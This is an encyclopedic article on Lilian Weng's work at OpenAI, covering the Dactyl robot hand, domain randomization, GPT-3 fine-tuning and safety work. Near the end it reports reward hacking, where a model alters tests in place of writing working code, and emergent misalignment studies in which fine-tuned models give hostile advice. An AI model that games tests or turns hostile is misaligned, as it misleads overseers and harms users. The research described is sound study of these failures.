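# Lilian Weng's work at OpenAI, 2018 to 2024: robotics, applied AI and safety

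## Lilian Weng's posts at OpenAI and the terms needed to follow them

Lilian Weng is an artificial intelligence researcher who worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from 2018 to November 2024. She spent her first years there working on a robot hand, then led a team that put the company's text-writing models to practical use, and from 2023 led its work on making released models safe. She left as vice president of research and safety and co-founded another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. Constantin (2026) reports in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* that she returned to OpenAI in July 2026 to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones.

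### Training, earlier jobs and Lil'Log

Weng studied social networks before she worked in AI. According to iFeng's Chinese profile *裸辞48小时后，北大才女翁荔入职OpenAI* (2026), she entered Peking University in 2005 to study information management and later earned a doctorate at Indiana University Bloomington on complex networks and the spread of information. The Org's career listing, *Lilian Weng*, also includes the University of Hong Kong in her undergraduate studies.

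In a short abstract from August 2015, *Learning Human Dynamics with Big Data from Online Social Networks*, Weng (2015) divided that research into the people who share information, the features of what they share, and how a network's shape affects what spreads through it. One aim was to predict which items would go viral. She used graph theory, simulation and machine learning, including programs that sort data into classes. She also warned that a badly drawn sample can bias the results, that findings from one platform may not hold on another, that outsiders cannot check work done on private data, and that people behave differently online and off.

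By then she was a data scientist at Dropbox, the file-storage company, where she also worked as a software engineer. She then became a machine learning engineer at Affirm, a financial technology company. Rafieyan, in *Lilian Weng, vice president of research and safety at OpenAI*, lists Facebook beside Dropbox and Affirm as if the three jobs were alike, but The Org and iFeng describe her time at Facebook as internships. Their version is more specific and probably right.

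In 2017, shortly before she joined OpenAI, Weng started a blog called Lil'Log, where she published her study notes. She explained why in an interview on OpenAI's website, *The power of continuous learning* (2022). She had come late to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and still thought of herself as a "newbie". She was reading more papers than she could keep organized, and she believed that teaching something was the best way to check that she had learned it.

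The posts are long surveys of other people's research, and many take half an hour or more to read. Those on the front page of Weng's blog, *Lil'Log*, cover topics from the design of language models to attacks on them, the quality of human-labelled data and the tendency of models to make things up. The blog found readers well outside OpenAI. In 2021 Weng was an invited speaker at a workshop on new ways of sharing scientific understanding, according to ICLR's *Lilian Weng* (2021). ICLR is one of the main machine learning conferences.

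### Posts and dates

| Dates | Post | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 to about August 2020 | Research scientist, robotics team | Teaching a robot hand to turn a block and then to solve a Rubik's cube |
| Early 2021 to 2023 | Head of applied AI research | Putting language models to practical use, and the first safety tools for them |
| 2023, after GPT-4's launch in March, to 2024 | Head of safety systems | Making released models safe to use |
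| August 2024 to 15 November 2024 | Vice president of research and safety | The same, with a wider range of safety research under her |

Sources disagree most about when she joined OpenAI. PrometheusRoot's online profile *Lilian Weng* gives 2017, Rafieyan and iFeng give 2018, and The Org gives February 2018. The confusion may come from her farewell post, quoted in VOI's *Lilian Weng's Main Security Researcher Resigns From OpenAI*, in which she wrote that she had worked at OpenAI for "almost 7 years" and would stay until 15 November. Some later accounts dropped the "almost". From February 2018 to that day is six years and nine months, so her phrase was accurate and "seven years" rounds it up.

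Other evidence fits a start in February 2018, though only The Org gives the month. Weng co-wrote a paper on the robot hand from August 2018, so she had arrived by then. She told OpenAI's interviewer that she spent her first two and a half years on robotics and began leading applied AI research at the beginning of 2021. If she started in February 2018, her robotics years ended around August 2020, a few months before the next post. A start in 2017 would make that gap longer.

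When OpenAI later made Mia Glaese "VP of Research and Safety", The Next Web called the role newly created, but Rafieyan had already given Weng that title, her last at OpenAI, in 2024. The Next Web gives only a year, 2024, for when Johannes Heidecke took over the safety systems post, so it is unclear whether Weng gave it up when she was promoted in August or when she left.

### OpenAI between 2018 and 2024

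OpenAI changed more during these years than Weng's job titles suggest. It began as a nonprofit research laboratory (Fortune, 2025). In September 2019 a technical director, Ashley Pilipiszyn, introduced it to guests at its San Francisco office as "an AI research lab of about 100 employees". It divided its research into what AI systems can do, how to make them safe and how to govern them, according to the transcript published by Girl Geek X (2019), which runs events for women in technology. Its showpieces that year were a program that had beaten the world champions at the video game Dota 2 and the robot hand, on which Weng gave a talk the same evening. OpenAI went on to release GPT-3, gain paying customers and, in November 2022, launch ChatGPT. A year after that launch it had about 770 employees. In September 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that it had gone "from an unknown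 research lab to an important company", in a letter reproduced by Fortune (2024). A failure in Weng's own work usually meant a dropped block in 2019, but by 2023 it could expose the public to harmful text.

### Language models and how developers change them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to bring the network's output closer to what its makers want. A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. A program picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. A model that does this well enough can write, answer questions and follow instructions. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are language models, and ChatGPT is a service that runs on such models. The training text comes from people, and Weng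 pointed out in the 2022 interview that models inevitably pick up its flaws and biases.

Most companies that use these models don't have a copy of them. Their software calls the models through an *API*. The customer's program sends text over the internet, the model runs on OpenAI's computers, and the reply comes back. An *endpoint* is one service within the API. One endpoint might continue a piece of text, while another checks text for threats or hate. Through the API, the developer can watch how customers use a model and cut them off, which it could not do if it had given them the model.

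*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. For instance, developers can take a model trained on a vast range of text and train it again on a few thousand well-answered customer questions, so that it answers in that style. The change lasts because it is in the model's weights. A carefully worded request can also steer a model, but it does so "without updating the model weights", as Weng wrote in a 2023 post, so its effect ends with the conversation.

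*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns a higher score becomes more likely. At the 2019 event Brooke Chan, an engineer on the Dota project, compared it to training a dog. A dog will eventually sit on its own, and a treat at that moment strengthens the habit. It will rarely roll over by chance, so the trainer first rewards it for lying down, then for leaning to one side. Chan's team similarly gave its program points for gold and kills, because it would have learned too slowly if rewarded only for winning.

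The method's weakness is that the learner pursues a high score even when that isn't what the trainer wanted. Weng wrote a post about this problem, called reward hacking, two weeks after she left OpenAI. In one of her examples, a language model asked to write working code learns to alter the tests instead. OpenAI used reinforcement learning throughout her time there. The company trained the robot hand with it, and a version in which people's judgements of a model's answers supply the score became a standard way to train language models to behave well.

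A *classifier* is a model that assigns an input to categories, such as "contains a threat of violence". A developer can place one beside a language model to check what users send in and what the model sends back. Classifiers usually give a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the system acts. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also stops more harmless text, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better classifier.

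*Red teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system fail before others do. With a language model, testers write requests meant to draw out something the developer has trained it to withhold, and the developer then works on whatever got through. When users do the same, they call a successful request a jailbreak. Researchers first studied such attacks mostly on systems that recognise images, where an attacker can change every pixel by a tiny amount and calculate which changes help. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, which makes attacks on text harder to compute, as Weng explained in an October 2023 post. People can still find them by trial and error. A red team's failure to find any is only weak evidence that the model is safe, because someone else may think of a request the team did not.

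### Who did what

Nearly everything Weng worked on at OpenAI was joint work, and her own share is hard to measure. The author lists of the robot papers show that she belonged to the team, but they are alphabetical, so her position doesn't indicate how much she contributed. She is fifteenth of sixteen authors on *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) and fifteenth of eighteen on *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019). The lists also leave out some people who contributed. For the 2018 paper, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained the hand with unmodified software from the Dota project and thanked a former employee for repairing the hardware.

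A contribution statement, in which a team lists who did what, is better evidence, and Akkaya and colleagues attached a detailed one to the Rubik's cube paper. But team members write these statements themselves. A statement can also list someone as working on the simulator or the cameras without establishing whether the project would have failed without them.

Weng's own accounts add some detail about her role. A speaker's biography from her robotics years, Girl Geek X's *Lilian Weng*, describes her writing code, trying out ideas, reading papers and "hacking hardware". In her farewell post, she recalled having to learn robotics from the algorithms down to the firmware, the low-level software inside the machine. She nearly always writes "we" when she describes results. In the 2022 interview, she used "I" when she spoke of taking charge of the applied team and of wanting to reduce social bias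 in DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, which drew only women when asked for a nurse. She credited the remedy to work "with the team". OpenAI published that interview and had asked her which projects made her most proud, so it is not a good source on failures.

Press profiles add little to this. iFeng calls her a core contributor to the robot hand without naming a task. Huxiu's *翁荔因健康问题离职Thinking Machines Lab后次日重返OpenAI* (2026) more safely calls her one of the authors, but it takes its description of the applied team's safety work from OpenAI's own material, so it doesn't independently confirm that description. Her blog, Lil'Log, is much closer to being her work alone. Its posts review published research, so they show what she had read and what worried her, but they mention her team's work only in passing.

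It is therefore fair to credit methods and results to the teams that produced them, and to credit Weng by name only for work that a document assigns to her or that she describes as her own. From 2021 she was also a manager, so she shares responsibility for what her team took on and what it allowed, including the mistakes, even if she did not think of every idea. Establishing what she argued for in meetings, and which arguments she lost, would require internal records or the testimony of colleagues.

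## Training a robot hand in simulation, 2018 to 2020

When Weng joined OpenAI's robotics team, it had been trying for about nine months to make a humanlike robot hand solve a Rubik's cube. The attempt began in May 2017, according to Akkaya and colleagues' blog post on the final result. By July 2017 the team could solve the cube in a simulator, but a year later the real hand could still only turn a solid block. In October 2019 the team announced that the hand had solved the cube.

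### The hand and its first task

The team used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand on sale since 2005. It has 24 joints but only 20 actuators, the devices that pull its tendons, because the last two joints of each finger except the thumb bend together. Few people had adopted it, which Andrychowicz and colleagues blamed on the difficulty of controlling such a complex machine.

Weng explained in a talk why the team wanted to control a humanlike robot hand (Girl Geek X, *OpenAI Lightning Talks and Panel (Video + Transcript)*, 2019). She said that factory arms and medical robots replay programmed movements or need a person to operate them, and that they do not understand their surroundings. A humanlike hand could do many of the jobs people do, she said, if someone found a way to control it well.

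In the block task, a researcher puts a block on the hand's palm and the computer sets a target orientation. The hand has to turn the block to within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target, and then a new target appears. A trial ends when the hand drops the block, takes more than 80 seconds on one target, or reaches 50 targets in a row. OpenAI called the system Dactyl.

### Why the team trained in a simulator

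Reinforcement learning needs millions of attempts. In her talk, Weng gave several reasons against collecting them by running many robots side by side. Robot hands break easily, so building and maintaining many of them would be expensive. Switching to a new task or robot would be hard. Small changes in a robot's condition can make the data already collected from it useless.

A simulator avoids all of this. The team ran copies of its simulated hand on 384 machines, which together produced about two years of experience per hour. Two years is about 17,500 hours, so Weng compared the setup to 17,000 physical robots working at once.

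Simulators are never quite accurate. The simulated hand turned its joints directly instead of pulling on tendons, and its fingers were rigid, whereas real fingertips give a little. Weng (2019), in *Domain Randomization for Sim2Real Transfer*, attributed such inaccuracies to wrong values for quantities such as friction and mass and, "more fatally", to wrong physics, as when soft surfaces collide. A network trained in one simulator can learn to depend on that simulator's errors. A similar mismatch between training data and real use later caused problems in OpenAI's moderation work.

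### How the block-turning system worked

The team used *domain randomization*, which means varying a simulator's physics and appearance during training so that what is learned also works on a real robot. Weng traced the idea to 2016, when researchers trained a drone to fly indoors by changing the colours and textures of simulated walls and furniture. A network that must work in thousands of different simulated worlds can't rely on the details of any one of them, and the real world may be similar enough to those worlds for the network to work there too.

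The simulator drew new physical values for each attempt and kept them until the attempt ended. Andrychowicz and colleagues let the block's size vary by 5% either way, friction by 30% and the weights of the block and the hand's parts by 50%. They also simulated problems that occur on a real robot, including delayed commands, slack in the motors, noisy readings and position markers that briefly disappear. They gave the block small random pushes to represent effects they had not modeled.

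Inside these simulations the team trained a *control policy*, the network that controls the hand's movements. About 12 times a second, it received the positions of the five fingertips and the block, along with the rotation still needed, and output how far to move each joint. It earned points for bringing the block closer to the target, gained 5 more for reaching it and lost 20 for dropping the block. The team didn't use the hand's touch sensors because it couldn't simulate their readings well.

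The control policy also had a memory that carried information from one moment to the next. Since the physical values stayed fixed during an attempt, the first few movements could reveal something about them, such as how heavy the block was or how fast a finger moved. Andrychowicz and colleagues checked this by training another program to predict from the memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average. After five seconds of handling, the program was right 80% of the time.

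A separate vision model estimated the block's position and orientation from three cameras. The team trained it only on rendered images, with random lighting, materials, textures and camera positions. Some of the images looked "totally unrealistic", Weng said, but the model still worked on real photographs. Its average error was about 3 degrees and 3 millimetres on rendered images, and 5 degrees and 9 millimetres on real ones.

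The team used the two networks together to run the real hand. The vision model located the block, and the control policy chose the hand's movements. A motion-capture system still had to track the fingertips, so the hand could work only inside its metal cage.

### Results with the block

In her talk, Weng compared versions of the system by their median number of consecutive successes, up to a maximum of 50. Without randomization, the control policy was perfect in simulation but had a median of 0 on the real hand. Randomization raised that median to 13. Andrychowicz and colleagues ran ten trials of each version, and their fuller results show which parts of the system mattered.

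| Version | Median on the real hand | Worst and best trial |
|---|---|---|
| All randomization | 13 | 1 and 50 |
| No randomization | 0 | 0 and 6 |
| Physics not randomized | 2 | 1 and 7 |
| No delays, slack or other added faults | 2 | 0 and 16 |
| No noise in the readings | 8.5 | 1 and 45 |
| All randomization, control policy without memory | 3.5 | 0 and 15 |
| All randomization, cameras locating the block instead of markers | 11.5 | 1 and 46 |

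The evidence for randomization is strong. The team tested the first five versions on the same robot in the same period and alternated between them, so a change in the hardware would have affected them all. It tested the last two at other times, after breakages and repairs, so the evidence for memory is weaker. Results also vary widely within each row, so small differences, such as 13 against 11.5, show very little.

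Randomization made training much slower. Weng said the control policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience to reach 40 successes in a plain simulator and about 100 years in a fully randomized one. At two simulated years per hour, these amounts take about an hour and a half and 50 hours, respectively.

The hand learned several techniques that people use, such as pivoting an object between two fingers, without being shown them or rewarded for them. For precise grips it tended to use the little finger, which has an extra joint on this hand. MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube* quotes Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist who was not on the team, as saying she was "kind of amazed" by the block result.

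The skill did not carry over well to other shapes. After extra training on an eight-sided prism, the hand managed a median of 5 rotations, and with a ball it never managed more than a few. The block's edge sometimes caught in a screw hole that the simulator didn't include. The wrist joint broke more often than any other part, and locking it raised the block median to 28.5 rotations.

A bigger weakness of the 2018 result was that it depended on months of manually adjusting the ranges to suit one particular robot. In 2019 Akkaya and colleagues ran the 2018 control policy again on their hand, which they had since modified, and its median fell from 13 to 2. They then trained a new policy on their updated simulator with the 2018 ranges, and it had a median of 50 in simulation but only 1 on the hand.

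### Automatic domain randomization

For the Rubik's cube, Akkaya and colleagues used *automatic domain randomization*, in which the computer sets the range of each physical value in the simulation. Training starts in a single simulated world, with every value set to the team's best estimate. Each range then grows or shrinks depending on how well the control policy performs at the ends of that range.

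1. Pick one parameter at random, such as the size of the cube, and fix it at the upper or lower edge of its current range.
2. Draw all the other parameters at random from their own current ranges.
3. Run the control policy in that world and record how many successes it achieves.
4. After 240 such runs at the same edge, take the average and clear the record.
5. If the average is 20 or more, move that edge outward by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, move it inward by 0.02. Otherwise leave it alone.

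About half of all runs tested an edge in this way. The other half drew every parameter from its current range, and the control policy learned from both.

The size of the cube shows how this works. The simulator sets it with the formula

size = 57 mm × e^(0.15λ)

where λ is the number that the procedure adjusts. At the start both edges of the range are at λ = 0, so every cube is 57 mm wide. The averages in this example are invented, but the rules and the resulting sizes are the real ones.

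| 240 runs at the upper edge | Average successes | Action | New upper edge (λ) | Largest cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 23 | Widen | 0.02 | 57.17 mm |
| Second batch | 21 | Widen | 0.04 | 57.34 mm |
| Third batch | 14 | Leave alone | 0.04 | 57.34 mm |
| Fourth batch | 9 | Narrow | 0.02 | 57.17 mm |
| Fifth batch | 22 | Widen | 0.04 | 57.34 mm |

The lower edge of the range moves separately, and widening it adds smaller cubes. By the end of training, the cube's size ranged from 49 to 66 mm. Each edge had therefore moved about 50 more steps outward than inward, which takes at least 12,000 runs per edge.

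The team compared sets of ranges by averaging the logarithm of each range's width. The average was 0.479 for the team's best cube policy and at most −0.569 for a policy trained with the 2018 ranges, so the automatic ranges were typically almost three times as wide.

The block task provided a fair comparison of the two methods. Akkaya and colleagues trained one control policy with the 2018 ranges and one with automatic ranges, each for about 14 days on the same amount of hardware. On the real hand, the median was 1 with the 2018 ranges and 11.5 with automatic ranges. Another policy with automatic ranges, trained for longer and on more machines, reached 42.

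The procedure can only vary what the simulator includes. To cover some of what the simulator leaves out, the team had a second network interfere with the hand's movements and push the cube around. Networks with random weights worked better for this than networks trained to be good opponents. Akkaya and colleagues thought this was because varied interference helped more than skilled opposition.

### Weng's part in the cube project

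The contribution statement in the cube paper lists Weng among five people who developed the vision model and among three, with Maciek Chociej and Peter Welinder, who applied automatic domain randomization to it. The same three wrote the program that rendered the training images. The statement also lists Weng among those who wrote software for the robot and those who wrote the paper.

Vision was harder for the cube than for the block because the model also had to estimate how far each face had turned. When trained without randomization, the model had an orientation error of 4 degrees in simulation but 129 degrees on real images. Hand-set randomization reduced the error on real images to 7.8 degrees. Automatic ranges reduced it only slightly further, to 7.5 degrees, though they improved the control policy much more.

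### Results with the Rubik's cube

The team broke the puzzle into two kinds of step. The hand either turned the top face by 90 degrees or flipped the whole cube to bring another face to the top. An ordinary computer program, Kociemba's algorithm, computed the sequence of steps in advance.

Most of the trials used a Giiker cube, a commercial toy with sensors that track how its faces have turned. The original could register only quarter turns, so the team rebuilt its insides to measure angles to within about 5 degrees. Cameras located the whole cube. In one set of trials, the team used a regular cube and relied on cameras to track the faces as well. For these trials, the team cut a corner off each centre sticker, because a plain square sticker looks the same after every quarter turn.

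The team gave each version ten trials. Each trial began with a solved cube, which the hand had to scramble by following a fixed sequence. This is as hard for the hand as solving a scrambled cube, and it meant the researchers didn't have to scramble the cube correctly before each trial. The sequence came from the software used for official competitions and consisted of 26 face turns and 17 flips, or 43 steps in all. The team counted 22 steps as half a scramble.

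| Training | How the system sensed the faces | Median steps | Reached half | Completed all 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 2 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors in the cube | 12.5 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, months, best version | Sensors in the cube | 22 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
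| The same best version | Cameras only | 10.5 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

These are the 60% and 20% success rates that OpenAI published. Ten trials are too few to estimate such rates precisely, and two successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. One failed trial of the best version ended at 42 steps, one short of the full scramble. The two-week runs also show how much the result depended on computing power. The team had trained on the cube for several months and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

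The team also interfered with the hand while it worked, putting a rubber glove on it, tying fingers together, covering it with a blanket and poking the cube with a toy giraffe. The hand could still turn and flip the cube, although the team didn't measure how often it succeeded.

The paper has better evidence that the control policy adapted during a trial, which comes from 10,000 simulated trials. Over a trial, the time per flip fell by about 1.6 seconds, to around 4 seconds. When the researchers wiped the policy's memory partway through, flips slowed down and then sped up again.

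### The dispute over "solving"

The most vocal critic was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often accuses AI companies of exaggeration. According to Wiltz's *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (2019), Marcus mainly objected that a standard algorithm had solved the puzzle and the network had only carried out the moves. He also objected to the low success rate, the modified hand and cube, and the lack of evidence that the skill extended to other objects. He called the work impressive but suggested a title about "manipulating" a cube instead of solving one.

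OpenAI's blog post names Kociemba's algorithm as the solver that chose the moves. A footnote adds that the team wanted to work on perception and handling objects, which were still difficult for machines. Computers could already work out the moves easily, so using a solver does not diminish what the hand did. But the title, "Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand", made it easy to think that the system had also learned to work out the moves. The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik’s Cube one-handed* cites a Washington Post headline that said the hand had learned to solve the cube "on its own".

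OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, dismissed the complaints as "bad faith criticism". Zachary Lipton, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, found the work interesting but disliked what he called "weapons-grade press releases".

The argument about sensors in the cube mattered more. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who led the robotics team, said the team had results without them, though weaker ones. Gary Marcus replied that the success rate on a full scramble without sensors was zero, and Zaremba answered, "Not true Gary." The published trials support Marcus. With cameras alone, the hand completed none of its ten attempts and never got beyond 31 of the 43 steps.

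### The end of the team and robot hands in 2026

OpenAI gave up robotics in October 2020, a year after the cube result and around the time Weng moved to other work. The decision became public only in July 2021, after Zaremba mentioned it on a podcast. *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) quotes him as still believing in the team's approach.

His main reason was a shortage of data. OpenAI was making its fastest progress in areas such as text, where large amounts of data already existed, and robotics had no equivalent. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* reports his estimate that pretraining, the initial training on a large body of existing data, improved a model 100 times more cheaply than the team's approach. He said that a robotics company would have continued, but that OpenAI was trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AI able to learn any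 task a person can. A spokesperson added that reinforcement learning from human feedback had brought faster progress. VentureBeat suggested that cost may also have played a part, since robotics is expensive and OpenAI had begun selling access to GPT-3.

Weng later named the cube project among those she was proudest of, and called it a "moonshot" in her interview with OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI takes another shot at building robots* reports that Altman called the robotics research premature and that OpenAI planned to return to the field.

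Researchers still use the team's methods. Ankur Handa, whom Andrychowicz and colleagues had thanked for exploratory work on the 2018 hand, published DeXtreme with others in 2023. In it, a different robot hand turns a large cube to one random target after another. *EigenDEXplore* (October 2026) uses DeXtreme to test a way of guiding a robot hand's learning with knowledge of human hand movements. It trains with automatic domain randomization and measures the width of the randomization ranges with the same formula as Akkaya and colleagues.

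The best method in that paper averaged 12.3 successes in a row. That number isn't comparable with OpenAI's because the hand, the cube and the amount of randomization all differ, but it shows that turning a cube in one hand is still hard enough to distinguish good methods from bad ones. Restricting the hand to humanlike combinations of finger movements worked poorly, possibly because turning a large cube requires finger positions that people rarely use.

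## Opening GPT-3 to customers: fine-tuning and the first safety checks

Weng began leading OpenAI's applied AI research team at the start of 2021, about half a year after the company opened GPT-3 to its first customers. By March 2021, tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 apps, and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins allowing customers to fine-tune GPT-3*. GPT-3's demonstrations were impressive, but it was often too unreliable for a paid product, and it could produce text that no company would want its users to see. OpenAI's applied group worked on both problems.

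### Who built what

In her 2022 interview with OpenAI, Weng said the applied group's job was to find the best way to use large language models in the real world, and to do it safely. In her farewell post two years later, she wrote that her team had launched the first versions of fine-tuning, embeddings and the moderation endpoint, which checks text for harmful content.

Documents from 2021 credit other people with the fine-tuning service. OpenAI's announcement, *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021), lists Rachel Lim, Michael Wu and Luke Miller as authors. AIwire's *GPT-3 Made Better* (2021) calls Lim the project's lead engineer and a member of the applied team. Neither mentions Weng. In the 2022 interview, the applied projects Weng said she was most proud of all concerned safety, and fine-tuning was not among them. Her farewell post is compatible with these accounts, since it was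 about what her team had launched. Lim and her colleagues deserve the credit for the engineering, and Weng probably managed the research side.

### How a customer fine-tunes a model

OpenAI first offered fine-tuning as a beta in 2021. Customers could train the three smaller versions of GPT-3 themselves but had to apply to use the largest, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning Beta Release*. In December the company opened customization to all API customers. The work went roughly like this:

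1. Write example pairs, each with a prompt and the answer the model should give. A tax company might pair a line from a bank statement with the right expense category.
2. Set some of the pairs aside for testing.
3. Upload the rest and start the training, which took a single command.
4. Run the new model on the pairs set aside and count the correct answers. A model can memorize its training examples, so only unseen ones show whether it has learned the task.
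5. Connect the product to the new model through the API, collect cases where it fails, and train again with those added.

During the beta, each round of training had to start from the original model because OpenAI could not yet fine-tune a model a second time.

Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the desired answer. A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the desired answer, training tries to reduce this quantity:

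loss = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each term is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The training program calculates whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the loss. Researchers still use this objective. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned their models with it and also counted only the tokens of the answer.

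Lim illustrated the benefit with English-to-German translation. Suppose the prompt is "Good morning" and the desired answer is "Guten Morgen". For simplicity, each German word counts as one token, and the probabilities are invented.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Guten" after "Good morning" | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Probability of "Morgen" after "Guten" | 0.90 | 0.98 |
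| Probability of the whole answer | 0.018 | 0.882 |
| Loss | 4.02 | 0.13 |

Almost all of the improvement is in the first word. The model in this example already knows some German, but the bare prompt doesn't show that the customer wants a translation. Fine-tuning lets the customer send only the English, instead of having to start every request with several English and German pairs.

The loss depends only on the answers in the customer's file, so training can change how the model behaves on other subjects without the loss showing it.

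### Fine-tuning or a better prompt

| | Better prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | A few examples, which must fit in the prompt | Fewer than 100 examples for a first benefit, and more for further gains |
| Cost of preparation | Writing and testing the prompt | Preparing the data; OpenAI did not charge for training during the beta |
| Cost of each request | Standard rate, but the customer pays for the examples every time | Higher rate, but a much shorter prompt |
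| Changing the task | Edit the prompt | Prepare new data and train again |

Whether fine-tuning saved money depended on the length of the prompt. Suppose a customer used 600 tokens of examples, a 50-token question and a 50-token answer. By removing the examples, fine-tuning would cut the total from 700 tokens to 100. Each request would then cost less if the price per token was less than seven times as high.

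OpenAI mainly argued that customization made GPT-3 more reliable. Lim told AIwire that the difference between 85% and 95% accuracy could decide whether people would pay for a product. OpenAI reported that one customer's correct outputs had risen from 83% to 95%, and that customization had cut one customer's unreliable outputs from 17% to 5%. These may well be the same result, since 83% and 17% add up to 100%, as do 95% and 5%.

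The announcement also gave results for named customers. Keeper Tax, which looks for tax deductions in bank records, added about 500 examples a week, and its accuracy rose from 85% to 93%. Viable, which summarizes customer feedback, improved its accuracy from 66% to 90%. OpenAI found that fine-tuning was two to four times as accurate as prompting on grade-school math problems. VentureBeat reports that this experiment used 8,000 examples.

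These figures make it likely that fine-tuning helped with narrow, repetitive tasks. They are weak evidence about the typical customer, because OpenAI chose which successes to publish and did not say how many customers had tried fine-tuning without benefit. OpenAI also said that quality tended to rise by a similar amount each time the number of examples doubled. Going from 1,000 examples to 2,000 would therefore help about as much as going from 100 to 200, so each further improvement of the same size requires more additional examples.

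### Embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. In a 2021 survey on her blog, Weng described one way to train a model to produce embeddings, which aims to place similar items close together and dissimilar ones far apart. A customer sends text to the embeddings endpoint and gets back numbers that its own software can compare. A search for "money back" can find a page about refunds even if the two have no words in common. The service has outlasted the original GPT-3. OpenAI announced a round of model shutdowns in 2026, but according to a correction in *Deprecation notice*, a post on its developer forum, the embedding model text-embedding-3-small would stay.

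### Tests for harmful output

By December 2022, Weng's team had built test data and tasks to measure how readily a language model produced hateful, sexual or violent text. It had also built a classifier to detect unwanted content and identify why it was unacceptable. The team was still working on ways to make the models produce less of this content.

In a test of this kind, developers usually give the model a fixed set of prompts, collect several answers to each and count the harmful ones. They can use the count to compare two versions of a model. It is a less reliable guide to how often customers will see harmful text, because their requests differ from the test prompts. Weng gave no results in the interview, so it is unclear how well these tests worked.

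### Reducing bias in DALL·E's images

Weng's other safety example was social bias in DALL·E, which she said produced only white people when asked for a professor. Her team built a pipeline to reduce such bias and a procedure for measuring how well the pipeline worked by having people judge the images.

This was probably the method that OpenAI had introduced on 18 July 2022. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says that the method was applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, as in "firefighter". In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The company did not publish the underlying percentages. If the figure compares shares of users, at most about 8% said so before the change, since 12 times any larger share would exceed 100%.

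OpenAI did not explain how the method worked, but users soon found a clue. Twitter user Andy Baio gave DALL·E the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". Some of the images showed people holding signs with words such as "woman" and "black", which suggested that the system was adding these words to the end of prompts. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reported that it seemed to be doing so covertly.

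Adding words to a prompt is quick and needs no retraining, but the model keeps the associations it learned from its training images. The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases* made this criticism while accepting that the images had become more varied. OpenAI also worked on the training data. Its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that filtering out graphic and explicit images for safety sometimes made bias worse by leading models to produce fewer pictures of women, which the company had to correct separately.

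Other image generators later had the same problem. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, found that recent attempts to reduce bias had either failed to produce varied images or added diversity where it was inappropriate. They doubted that changing prompts would be enough. Weng's earlier description of her team's work as "just a start" seems fair.

### How customer fine-tuning can undo safety training

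OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, but a customer who fine-tunes a model changes the weights shaped by that training. Stanford HAI, a university artificial intelligence institute, warned in a January 2024 policy brief that fine-tuning could weaken these safeguards and that no known remedy was guaranteed to prevent it. It also argued that a closed model that customers can fine-tune carries risks much closer to those of a model anyone can download. Even harmless data can cause some of this damage, so a customer may weaken the safeguards by accident.

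Researchers have since found that training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to code. It gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, including advice to hire a hitman, while the original model gave none.

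In control experiments, models trained on secure code did not show the effect. Neither did models trained on the same flawed code in examples where the user had asked for it, such as to teach a class. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intent behind the answers mattered more than the code itself. The affected models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a test that only counts refusals could miss the problem.

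The 20% figure overstates how often this happens in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that Betley and colleagues had selected the eight questions, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

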